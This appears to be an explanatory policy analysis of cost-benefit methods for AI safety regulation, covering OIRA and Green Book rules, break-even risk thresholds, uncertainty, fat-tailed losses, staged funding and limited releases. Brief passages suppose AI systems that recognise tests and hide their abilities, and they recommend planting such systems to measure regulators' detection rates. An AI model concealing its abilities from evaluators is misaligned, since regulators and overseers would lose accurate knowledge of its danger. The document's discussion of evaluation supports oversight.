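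Repealing a safety rule has also become easier. In an October 2025 memo, the acting head of OIRA told the office to review most deregulatory actions within 28 days instead of 90, and within 14 days where an agency considers the old rule plainly unlawful. Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) that these deadlines leave the office practically no time to consider the economic effects. The memo also lists benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, including greater private freedom.

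In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency went further and declined to put a money value on the health benefits of a rule on gas turbine emissions. According to Fraas and colleagues, the agency had published such estimates for some thirty years and gave uncertainty as its reason for omitting them this time. If other agencies followed this precedent, the benefits of an AI safety rule would be among the first they left out of their analyses, because those benefits are far more uncertain than the health effects of air pollution.

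### How British rules treat the case

The British government uses the same guidance for spending and regulation, so it would cover both the extra budget and the delay. *The Green Book* (updated February 2026) is mandatory for departments proposing significant public spending. It calls the break-even point a switching value, the value at which an option stops being worth the money. Analysts must calculate switching values for at least their preferred option. In the main case, the switching values for annual risk are 0.018% and 1.7%.

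Several other instructions would change the numbers. Analysts normally assess a regulation over its starting year and the ten years after it. They discount money costs at 3.5% a year but effects on life and health at 1.5%. The deaths avoided therefore lose value more slowly than the costs, which lowers both thresholds by about 9%.

Analysts must also correct for optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. They should base the size of the correction on their department's past errors. If they raised all the costs by 20% and cut the upgrade's effectiveness by a third, the thresholds would rise by 80%, to about 0.032% without a delay and 3% with one.

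The Green Book's definition of social value as the value a proposal brings to UK residents matters more. If a million deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, only about 8,400 would be in the UK. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold without a delay would rise from 0.018% to about 2.1%. A British regulator could therefore fail the test even if it protected the whole world. Ministers who want to count foreign lives should say so and show both results.

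The 3.5% discount rate includes one percentage point for catastrophic risk, according to the UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*. This covers disruptions, such as natural disasters, that are not directly connected with the project. The 1% is not an official estimate of the risk from AI.

The British rules allow more for benefits that are hard to measure. They forbid departments to reject a proposal only because its ratio of benefits to costs is below a fixed number. A proposal with a ratio below one can still be good value if it has large benefits that nobody can price, and the Green Book gives national security as a typical example. It also warns that ordinary ranges often miss rare and extreme outcomes, such as a pandemic. This flexibility is reasonable, but it lets a department approve a weak proposal by calling it a security measure. A switching value helps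 here too, because the department can state how much the unpriced benefit would have to be worth to justify the proposal, and defend that figure.

### Could this kind of analysis block AI rules?

Some people who favour strict rules for the most capable AI systems fear that cost-benefit analysis will block those rules, because the costs of slowing AI are fairly easy to express in dollars but the benefits depend on a probability that nobody can measure. In the 30-day case, an analyst can defend the $8.2 billion cost with sales figures but has to guess the probability used to calculate the benefits.

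Cost-benefit analysis seldom has much influence on regulation. Agencies often write it after deciding what the rule will contain, and OIRA has recorded only about 6% of rules as withdrawn during its review. Courts have mostly asked whether an agency gave reasons for its choices and have seldom examined the calculations. They may become stricter, since the Supreme Court ended a related form of deference to agencies in 2024. Shapiro writes in The Regulatory Review that when the analysis has conflicted with what a president wanted, the president has almost always won.

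Cost-benefit analysis is also not inherently hostile to regulation, although early critics thought it was. Shapiro recalls that it began to support stricter environmental and health rules as economists got better at measuring their benefits. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because researchers have no past AI catastrophes to count in the way they counted people who fell ill from polluted air.

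The fear is most justified for a rule that imposes long delays and removes little risk, but such a rule should do badly under the analysis. Supporters would do better to shorten the delay than to attack the method. They have more reason to object to the ten-for-one test, which would block a good rule as readily as a bad one. An honest break-even calculation would help them make that argument.

### A review that starts from the risk

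A cost-benefit analysis is useful only if someone asks for it, and Livermore observed that the American system reviews the rules agencies propose but overlooks their decisions to propose nothing. This omission matters because, in Livermore's view, agencies do not always try to regulate as much as they can. If they did, a reviewer would only have to restrain them. Agencies also respond to lawsuits, hearings and small emergencies, and courts will not overturn a rule merely because the agency could have done more good by working on something else.

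He proposes a Catastrophic Risk Review, in which OIRA would look across the government for worthwhile measures that no agency is pursuing. Other agencies would take part, and the public would have at least one chance to comment. The review could recommend research funding or new laws as well as regulations. It would first work through a backlog of neglected risks, then update its findings regularly.

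OIRA has done similar work before. Under President George W. Bush, it sent agencies "prompt letters" urging them to consider particular measures that looked worthwhile. Under President Obama, it had agencies re-examine their existing rules, and they changed many of them, with considerable savings. Livermore adds that OIRA is already overstretched and would need more money for the work.

For the AI testing centre, such a review could publish the break-even risk for several budgets and say which agency has the power to act. But OIRA answers to the president, and Livermore made his proposal in 2022, before the changes that led Shapiro to conclude that regulatory cost-benefit analysis can survive only outside the executive branch. Fraas and colleagues suggest that Congress have one of its own agencies, such as the Congressional Budget Office, estimate the effects of major rules and repeals, or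 pay independent researchers to do it. They concede that this would inform the public but would not bind the executive branch. It would also miss cases where agencies fail to act, unless Congress asked for studies of rules that nobody had proposed. It seems best to have a congressional agency carry out the kind of review that Livermore wanted from OIRA.

### Errors a reviewer should catch

The most common mistake is to assume that the regulator removes all the risk. Suppose the annual risk is 0.1%, so that the expected harm is $10 billion a year, and the upgrade and a 30-day delay together cost $8.3 billion a year. The upgrade removes only 5% of the harm, which is worth $500 million, so society would lose $7.8 billion a year. An analysis that assumed the upgrade removed all the harm would instead show a gain of $1.7 billion. A reviewer can catch this mistake by checking whether the analysis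 includes an effectiveness figure. If it doesn't, it implicitly assumes 100%.

Using the wrong baseline can distort the estimate just as much. A 10-day review costs $2.7 billion a year in delay if there was no review before, but saves $5.5 billion a year if it replaces a 30-day one. The estimated net benefit of the same regulator therefore differs by $8.2 billion a year between the two baselines. An analysis of American policy should not use the 30-day baseline unless a mandatory review is already law or very likely to become law.

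Government analysts often get the baseline wrong. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, graded the baselines in 72 American regulatory analyses from 2008 to 2010 and gave them an average of 2.4 out of 5. In 15 analyses the agency asserted a baseline without evidence, and in another four the baseline was unclear or missing. *Consumer's Guide to Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Dudley et al., 2017) lists the baseline among ten things a non-specialist should check, along with whether the agency fairly compared the reasonable alternatives. In Britain, analysts must always keep the business-as-usual option on the shortlist, which makes the baseline harder to hide.

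An analyst can easily count deterrence twice. If the 5% comes from a study of inspected workplaces, it already includes the effect of whatever employers did because they feared another visit. Adding another 5% for deterrence would halve the threshold from 0.018% to 0.009% without any new evidence. The reviewer should ask what the original study measured. An analyst who estimates deterrence separately should combine the two percentages with the formula given earlier instead of adding them.

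Analysts can also confuse the average effectiveness of the whole budget with the marginal effectiveness of the extra money. Suppose the cheap regulator removes 15% of the risk and the expensive one removes 20%. The extra $90 million then removes five percentage points, and the upgrade breaks even at an annual risk of 0.018%. An analyst who instead applies the expensive regulator's average of 0.2 points per million dollars would credit the extra money with 18 points and wrongly put the threshold at 0.005%.

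The average can also mislead in the other direction. If the cheap regulator's tests are too weak to change any decision, all of the benefit comes from the $90 million spent beyond the first $10 million. The reviewer should ask for separate estimates of how much of the expected harm each regulator would remove, and subtract one from the other.

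## Deciding when the size of the risk is uncertain

A break-even threshold is useful only if a ministry can compare it with the actual risk, which experts put anywhere from negligible to several per cent. In the earlier case, an upgrade that adds ten days of delay breaks even at an annual risk of 0.57%. The examples below also assume that case's loss of $10 trillion, and their figures are illustrative unless a source is named.

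### Which probability to use

Take two estimates of the annual risk, 0.01% and 2%, and suppose they are equally credible. The upgrade is a fixed option, meaning that it costs the same and removes the same 5% of the risk whichever estimate is right. The harm it avoids is then proportional to the risk, so its average benefit depends only on the average risk:

0.5 × 0.01% + 0.5 × 2% = about 1%

This is above 0.57%, so the upgrade is worth buying. An analyst who wanted a "typical" figure might take the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 0.14%, and reject the upgrade. The median can be even more misleading. If three experts in five say 0.01% and the other two say 2%, the median is 0.01% but the mean is 0.8%.

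Almost all of the 1% comes from the higher estimate, so the ministry should focus on how credible that estimate is. The upgrade passes if the 2% figure has more than a 28% chance of being right. Changing the lower figure from 0.01% to 0.001% makes practically no difference.

Over long periods, the analyst should calculate the total risk under each estimate before averaging. Over fifty years, the two estimates give a 0.5% and a 64% chance of catastrophe, which average 32%. Compounding the average annual risk of 1% would instead give 40%.

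In his simulations, Jones averages the best budgets for different assumptions, but a ministry needs a different calculation because it has to choose one budget before it knows which assumptions are right.

### When danger and detectability go together

The upgrade may remove a smaller share of the risk if the risk is high than if it is low, because an AI system that recognises tests and hides its abilities is both more dangerous and harder to catch. For example, a regulator might be 50% effective if the risk is low but only 5% effective if it is high.

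| Equally credible cases (illustrative) | Annual risk | Effectiveness | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.01% | 50% | 0.005% |
| High risk | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Average | 1.005% | 27.5% | 0.0525% |

Multiplying the average risk by the average effectiveness gives 0.276%, about five times the true average of 0.0525%. This makes the regulator appear to avoid $27.6 billion of harm a year instead of $5.25 billion. A 30-day review that cost $8.3 billion a year would therefore seem worthwhile, even though it would cost more than the harm avoided.

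The general formula is:

average of (e × P) = average e × average P + covariance of e and P

The covariance between risk and effectiveness is negative when the regulator works worst where the risk is highest. An analyst can account for this without calculating the covariance by estimating effectiveness separately for each level of risk, multiplying the two, and only then averaging the results.

The regulator could also be more effective when the risk is higher. If most of the danger came from careless misuse that ordinary tests reveal, the regulator might be 5% effective in the low-risk case and 50% effective in the high-risk one. It would then remove 0.5 percentage points of risk on average, nearly twice the product of the average risk and the average effectiveness.

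Linked risks also affect which safeguards are worth funding. In the table's example, making the regulator perfect in the low-risk case would avoid another $250 million of harm a year, while one extra percentage point of effectiveness in the high-risk case would avoid $1 billion. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, recommends a portfolio of diverse and uncorrelated regulatory strategies. This suits the problem well because a second safeguard is most valuable if it still works when the tests fail.

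### Losses without an upper limit

The loss, L, is uncertain too. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, showed that the expected loss from a catastrophe can be infinite. He called this the dismal theorem.

The decision depends on how quickly larger losses become less likely. A distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse. The next table assumes that a catastrophe costs at least $1 trillion. The last column counts no loss above $3.4 quadrillion, the value given earlier for the deaths of all Americans.

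| How much rarer a loss ten times as large is (illustrative) | Average loss with no limit | Average loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| About 32 times rarer | $3 trillion | $3 trillion |
| 10 times rarer | Infinite | $9 trillion |
| About 3 times rarer | Infinite | $116 trillion |

In the second row, losses of $1 trillion to $10 trillion add as much to the average as losses of $10 trillion to $100 trillion, and every higher tenfold range adds the same amount again.

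Weitzman argued that the expected value of an extra dollar after a catastrophe can be infinite, because a dollar is worth more to poorer people. With a utility curvature of 2, it is worth 100 times as much to people who are ten times poorer. The expected value is then infinite if each further tenfold fall in consumption is at most 100 times less likely than the one before. He also argued that limited data make fat tails hard to rule out. Even if the true risk has a thin tail, an analyst who must estimate its spread from a few observations should give extreme outcomes more weight than one who knows the spread.

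William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat, people's aversion to extreme poverty grows without limit, and society cannot learn and change course in time. Robert Pindyck objected that the value of an extra dollar must have some upper limit. Once an analyst sets that limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, or more.

Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that the infinite result cannot guide a budget. It would justify any expense on anything that might slightly reduce the risk, and a ministry could not use it to choose between two regulators. Weitzman did not recommend unlimited spending either. But a limit doesn't remove the difficulty. In the last column, the average loss still varies almost fortyfold depending on the tail, which nobody has measured. An analyst should therefore report the result for several tails and several limits,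 with a separate estimate of the regulator's effectiveness against the largest losses.

Kolt argues that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should give worst cases more weight. The mean already weights them by their probability and size. Some extra weight is reasonable because people would be poorer after a catastrophe, but an analyst who has allowed for that in L should not add the extra weight again.

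### Several catastrophes at once

A government also has to think about pandemics, nuclear war and other disasters. Martin and Pindyck show that it can't always judge prevention projects one at a time. In their example, each of two catastrophes will halve future consumption unless society prevents it. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later, and people would be willing to pay 40% to prevent it. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but carrying out both is worse than carrying out one.

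| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Paying for the first project makes people poorer today, so the second payment hurts more. Preventing the first catastrophe also leaves people richer later, so preventing the second matters less. Martin and Pindyck summarise their general rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". If B is the benefit of a project and K its cost, both measured as proportional changes in welfare, the government should choose the set of projects that maximises:

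(1 + sum of the B's) / (product of all the (1 + K)'s)

Picking the best single project first and then considering the rest can also go wrong. In one of their examples with three catastrophes, the project with by far the largest benefit is the best choice if society can afford only one, but the best overall plan is to skip it and carry out the other two.

An AI regulator costs much too little to cause this problem by itself. The $90 million upgrade costs about 0.0003% of US GDP, and even a 30-day delay costs only about 0.03%. Martin and Pindyck confirm that the ordinary test works for small projects if there aren't too many.

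A large project elsewhere can still affect a small one. If the government is already preventing a catastrophe that people would give up 20% of consumption to avoid, then under their formula (with a curvature of 2) the next project needs a benefit-cost ratio of 1.25 instead of 1. That adjustment is minor compared with the uncertainty about P and e. The interaction matters far more for spending on the scale Jones considers, where AI safety would take several per cent of GDP and compete with other large programmes.

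### Waiting to learn

So far we have assumed that the ministry decides only once whether to upgrade. If it expects to know more later, it may do better to leave itself able to change course, especially when some mistakes can't be undone.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's power. Nobody knows at first whether the disaster will happen, but every year without one makes people more confident. A sector should switch when:

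extra output now > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × lifetime loss if stuck

The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster later, starting with the least dangerous sectors while the others wait for confidence to grow. In the main example, the chance that the technology is harmful starts at 20%, and if it is harmful, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and annual damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

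In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because faster growth makes the eventual damage larger. It also makes a short delay less important, since most of the benefits are far in the future. But the 60-year result depends heavily on the 4% discount rate. At 3.8% growth, the damage grows almost as fast as the model discounts it, so permanent damage counts as 500 times its first-year amount, compared with about 71 times at 2.6% growth. A ministry should take the direction of the result seriously but ignore the number of years.

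Private firms adopt the technology too early because they ignore part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest sector-specific taxes, or a rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. Both require a regulator that knows where the damage would be greatest.

In the model, people learn only by waiting, but its formula for updating beliefs can also be used to estimate the value of a test. With the example's figures, twenty uneventful years would lower the chance that the technology is harmful from 20% to 8.4%. If the technology passed a test with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate, the chance would fall from 20% to 5.3%, which would otherwise take thirty uneventful years. Even with a 30% detection rate, a pass would lower the chance as much as five uneventful years. This is a strong argument for buying evaluation capacity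 early, provided the tests can detect the kind of harm in question.

### Testing with a limited release

A government can also learn by letting a few people use a system before everyone does. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that chooses how novel to make its algorithm. More novel algorithms are more useful, but their effects on outsiders are less certain. A trial with a small group reveals those effects, and the developer can then release the algorithm or withdraw it.

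Requiring approval before release isn't enough in this model, because developers still design algorithms that are too risky. Making developers pay for all the harm would solve the problem, but limited liability restricts how much they can be made to pay. Mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome when testing is cheap. The test stops the worst algorithms, and liability gives developers a reason to design safer ones.

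A later version under the same title, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), reaches a different conclusion, though it has not been peer reviewed. In the new model, developers are more optimistic about the risks than society is, and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. Suppose that a release would earn a developer $20 billion and that society expects it to cause $50 billion of harm. If the developer expects only $5 billion of harm, it will release the system even if it has to pay for all the harm the system causes.

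A tax based on the government's own estimate could stop that release, but it would not generally lead the developer to run a trial of the right size, because the developer's choice also depends on its private beliefs. If the government asked about those beliefs, the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be pessimistic. Under the best policy, the regulator first either allows full release or limits the system to a trial, and then uses the results to approve or withdraw it.

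The two versions differ partly because the later one's main model starts with an existing algorithm, so the regulator doesn't need to influence its design. A ministry that cares about both problems has reason to combine testing and approval with liability.

The best size for the trial depends on the ratio of the value of the information to the expected harm to society from each extra user. In one version of the formula, halving this ratio cuts the best size to a quarter. If release can't be reversed, a trial has no value, and the regulator should approve or forbid the system on the evidence it already has.

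That exception is important for catastrophic risk. A trial with real users is a poor way to find out whether a system can help someone make a biological weapon, because one user may be enough to cause the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues mention another way to learn, which is to have experts attack a system before its release, but they leave this out of their model for simplicity. For these dangers, a government should pay for this kind of testing before any other.

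The result also depends on whether the regulator or the developer is right about the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare using society's beliefs, so the regulator's greater caution is correct by assumption. A regulator that overestimated the risk would withhold useful systems. Better evaluation is valuable partly because it can correct the regulator's estimate as well as the developer's.

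### The case for learning from use

Some people think that society learns too little from waiting and laboratory tests. Guerreiro and colleagues report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that releasing products and learning from them is the only appropriate way to address AI's risks. They also describe earlier research in which society learns about AI's costs by using it, so faster adoption can be better if it is reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people might learn to use a technology safely by using it early, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

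The argument for learning from harms after release is convincing when the harms are common and limited. Developers can learn what to fix from a thousand bad medical answers, and a hospital can stop using the system. The argument is much weaker for a catastrophe that happens once. But a regulator that relied only on pre-release tests would miss what users discover, so it should spend part of its evaluation budget on monitoring systems already in use.

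In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a firm learns about a technology by scaling it up, which risks making a dangerous technology irreversible, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns, so the best guarantee against the worst case is a cap on how fast the technology can grow, which the regulator adjusts over time. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), supports similar limited trials because they leave the firm free to stop when it receives bad news. The government can apply either rule without knowing everything the firm knows, but to enforce a speed limit, someone must measure how fast the technology is growing, which requires continuing access to the companies.

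The policy that best guards against the worst case may not give the best average result. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a related method, choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret across 13 assumptions about safety technology. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best policy under a given assumption.

Buying the ten-day upgrade would cause a regret of $2.8 billion a year if the risk were 0.01%, while rejecting it would cause a regret of $7.2 billion a year if the risk were 2%. Minimising the largest possible regret therefore favours buying, even if the 2% estimate has only a 1% chance of being right. At that probability, the upgrade would lose about $2.7 billion a year on average. Worst-case methods are a reasonable check when nobody can defend any probabilities, but their result can depend entirely on whether one frightening scenario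 is included.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) shows that a regulator may be unable to promise both that AI development will never become too dangerous and that it will not be delayed for long, because nobody knows how productive safety research is.

In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces the danger from all later AI models. The regulator caps the monthly danger and lets each stage of development arrive at most 12 months late. The numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from data. At full speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

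By the end, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. At the central estimate of productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing power devoted to it, so the total is 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, counting the permitted delay. If safety research were half as productive, it would need more than 34 months, and no policy could meet both the ceiling and the limit on delay.

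| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out, as a share of the central estimate | Can it guarantee both limits? | Loss of customer services over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No | n/a |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | n/a |
| 69% | Yes | 13% |
| 100% | Yes | 4.1% |

In the two successful cases, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then starts the original AI development schedule several months late. Its computing power keeps growing during the delay, so it can later follow that schedule with a smaller share and use much of the rest for safety. In the 69% case, customers receive no services until development finishes after 30 months. At the productivity level shown, both cases still have an 8% chance of catastrophe.

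Evidence that safety research is productive would therefore be very valuable, since it could make an impossible guarantee possible and then cut its cost by about two-thirds. A regulator also needs evaluators to estimate the danger each month so that it can enforce a ceiling. Gan assumes that they can do this accurately, which is optimistic.

In the model, delay can also increase risk, because slower development means longer exposure to dangerous AI models already in use, which can cause a catastrophe at any time. Delay reliably reduces risk only if someone uses the time to make AI safer. If safety research achieved nothing, a rule that reserved fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making companies use older models for their research would raise it by 16.8 points.

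In the full-speed scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. The thrift supervisor that lost its staff took about two years to recover, so a government that began hiring at the start of such a period would not be ready by the end. But early safety research may be less useful than the model assumes. If half the knowledge it produced stopped applying as models improved, Gan's policy would need safety research to be more productive than the central estimate.

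### Funding in stages

A ministry can act before it knows the size of the risk if it can change the budget as it learns more. For example, a regulator might cost $1.2 billion a year, including the cost of delays, and prevent $2 billion of harm a year if its tests work and none if they don't. A two-year pilot would cost $200 million, prevent no harm and show whether the tests work. The table gives the average net benefit over ten years, without discounting.

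| Plan (illustrative) | 50% chance that the tests work | 80% chance that the tests work |
|---|---|---|
| Fund nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Full size for ten years, whatever happens | −$2.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Pilot, then full size if the tests work | $3.0 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Full size now, closed after two years if the tests fail | $2.8 billion | $5.9 billion |

Most of the gain comes from being able to stop, and starting small adds little. If the tests have more than a 55% chance of working, the ministry should start at full size. In practice, governments find it hard to close agencies, which favours the pilot, but hiring skilled staff takes a long time, which favours an early start.

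A sensible compromise is to start with the things that take longest to set up and delay nobody, such as staff, secure facilities, access to models and a set of tests. At an average annual risk of 1%, a $90 million upgrade that causes no delay has to remove only 0.09% of the expected harm to justify its cost. The ministry doesn't need precise estimates to believe the upgrade would achieve this.

The power to delay releases should come later, because justifying it takes much better evidence. At the same average risk, a ten-day delay is worthwhile only if the upgrade removes at least 2.8% of the harm, and a 30-day delay only if it removes at least 8.3%. If effectiveness depends on risk as in the earlier example, the regulator removes 5.2% of the harm, which is enough to justify a ten-day delay but not a 30-day one. The law could authorise both stages at the start but release the second stage's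 money and powers only when the regulator meets published conditions. An emergency exception would let the government act sooner if a test revealed an immediate danger.

The ministry should write down the conditions for expanding and for cutting back before it sees the results, and have someone other than the regulator check them.

| What to measure | Reason to expand | Reason to cut back |
|---|---|---|
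| Detection of dangers planted by an outside team | The rate is high, including for severe dangers | The rate stays low after the regulator has paid for better tests |
| Extra computing per test | It still reveals new dangerous abilities | It no longer changes the results |
| Response to findings | Developers fix serious flaws or postpone releases | Findings change nothing, and new legal powers are unlikely |
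| Length of reviews | More staff would shorten them | Reviews delay releases but almost never change a decision |
| Comparison with developers' own tests | The regulator finds dangers that developers missed | Independent checks keep finding nothing new |

Estimating a regulator's detection rate precisely takes many test cases. If a regulator finds 12 of 20 planted dangers, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If it finds 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The planted dangers should include systems trained to hide their abilities.

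A lack of catastrophes is a poor reason to cut the budget. A ministry that started with equal confidence in the 0.01% and 2% estimates would need about 47 years without a catastrophe before its average risk estimate fell below the threshold for the ten-day upgrade. Even that calculation assumes the risk stays constant, and a year without a catastrophe from today's systems is weaker evidence about more capable ones.

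Evidence about how AI systems work could justify a cut much sooner. If researchers found a reliable way to show that a class of systems could not cause a catastrophe, the regulator could stop reviewing that class and move those staff to other classes. If the tests didn't work, the danger would remain, and the ministry should move the money to safeguards that don't depend on detecting it.
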